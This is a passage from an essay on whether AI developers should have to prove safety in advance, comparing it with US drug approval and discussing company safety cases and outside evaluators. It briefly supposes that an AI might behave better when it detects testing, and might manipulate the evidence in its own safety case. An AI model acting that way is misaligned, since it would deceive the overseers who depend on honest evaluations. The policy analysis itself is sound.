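People who want AI companies to prove safety in advance often point to medicines, and US drug law is a good example of what changing the burden does. Under a 1938 law, a company that wanted to sell a new drug had to send the Food and Drug Administration evidence that it was safe, and could go ahead if the agency didn't object within a set time. After 1962, the company also had to show that the drug worked, and it had to wait for the agency's approval, so a drug stayed off the market if the agency did nothing.

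OpenAI's stages look a little like drug trials, which begin with a few volunteers and expand as the evidence improves. In both cases the company runs most of the tests. The main difference is that an outside agency decides whether a drug passes. Regulators also have decades of experience with drug trials, while there is no agreed test for whether a highly capable AI is safe. An AI, unlike a drug, may also behave better when it detects that it is being tested.

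### Objections to making developers prove safety

Yampolskiy's view that nobody can prove such systems safe is also an objection to these rules. But no regulator demands that kind of proof for drugs or aircraft, and a safety case only has to show that the risk is acceptable. This answers the objection for most present systems, but not for superintelligence, where the developer may have no good evidence to offer. One reason, which Anthropic recognizes in its policy, is that by the time AI can do most of the work of AI research, it may also have produced much of the evidence in the safety case. Reviewers will then have to consider whether it manipulated that evidence.

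A more practical complaint is that companies judge their own cases. At OpenAI, an internal safety group makes recommendations, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. All the reviewers who can veto a training run are senior employees of a company that profits from its models. The dissent report would also be of little use if employees were afraid to disagree. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, one of whom (Wang) had helped lead the safety case program, wrote *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* to OpenAI's oversight bodies after the company fired them from its safety staff. They argued that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak, though their letter gives only one side of an employment dispute.

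OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 16, 2026) announced that METR and three other organizations would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. That should improve the evidence, but OpenAI still makes the decision. Outside graders who publish their results have even less power. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, but none of them had to change anything in response. Mistral came last despite being based in the EU, but this doesn't test the law, because the index came out a month before the Commission could fine anyone.

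Anthropic and OpenAI both say that outsiders should assess safety. Anthropic's policy recommends that third parties decide which safety arguments are adequate, ideally under national regulation. OpenAI's *AI policy window* calls for mandatory national rules and supports a California bill on independent safety assessments. Either company could promise today, without waiting for a law, to hold back any model that an outside reviewer rejects.

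Restrictions also have drawbacks. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards, and OpenAI says asking for stronger evidence slows its releases. Drug approval has the same problem, since patients can die while they wait for a medicine that works. Anthropic roughly followed the stakes threshold when it added low-burden filters on suspicion but gave up its more demanding promise to pause. The most demanding measures are also the ones that would matter most in the worst case, and a company that needs strong evidence before using them may not get it in time.

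Rules triggered by demonstrated danger have worked tolerably well when early failures were small. OpenAI called the Hugging Face break-in a "warning shot" and rebuilt its research systems afterwards. Similarly, the US Congress passed the 1962 drug law after thalidomide, a sedative, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in other countries. The drug was not on sale in the United States because one official, Frances Kelsey, had kept asking the manufacturer for better evidence. As with LeCun's jet engines, people could learn from the failure because it was limited. Anyone who proposes waiting for demonstrated danger should have to explain why they expect the first serious AI failure to be limited too.
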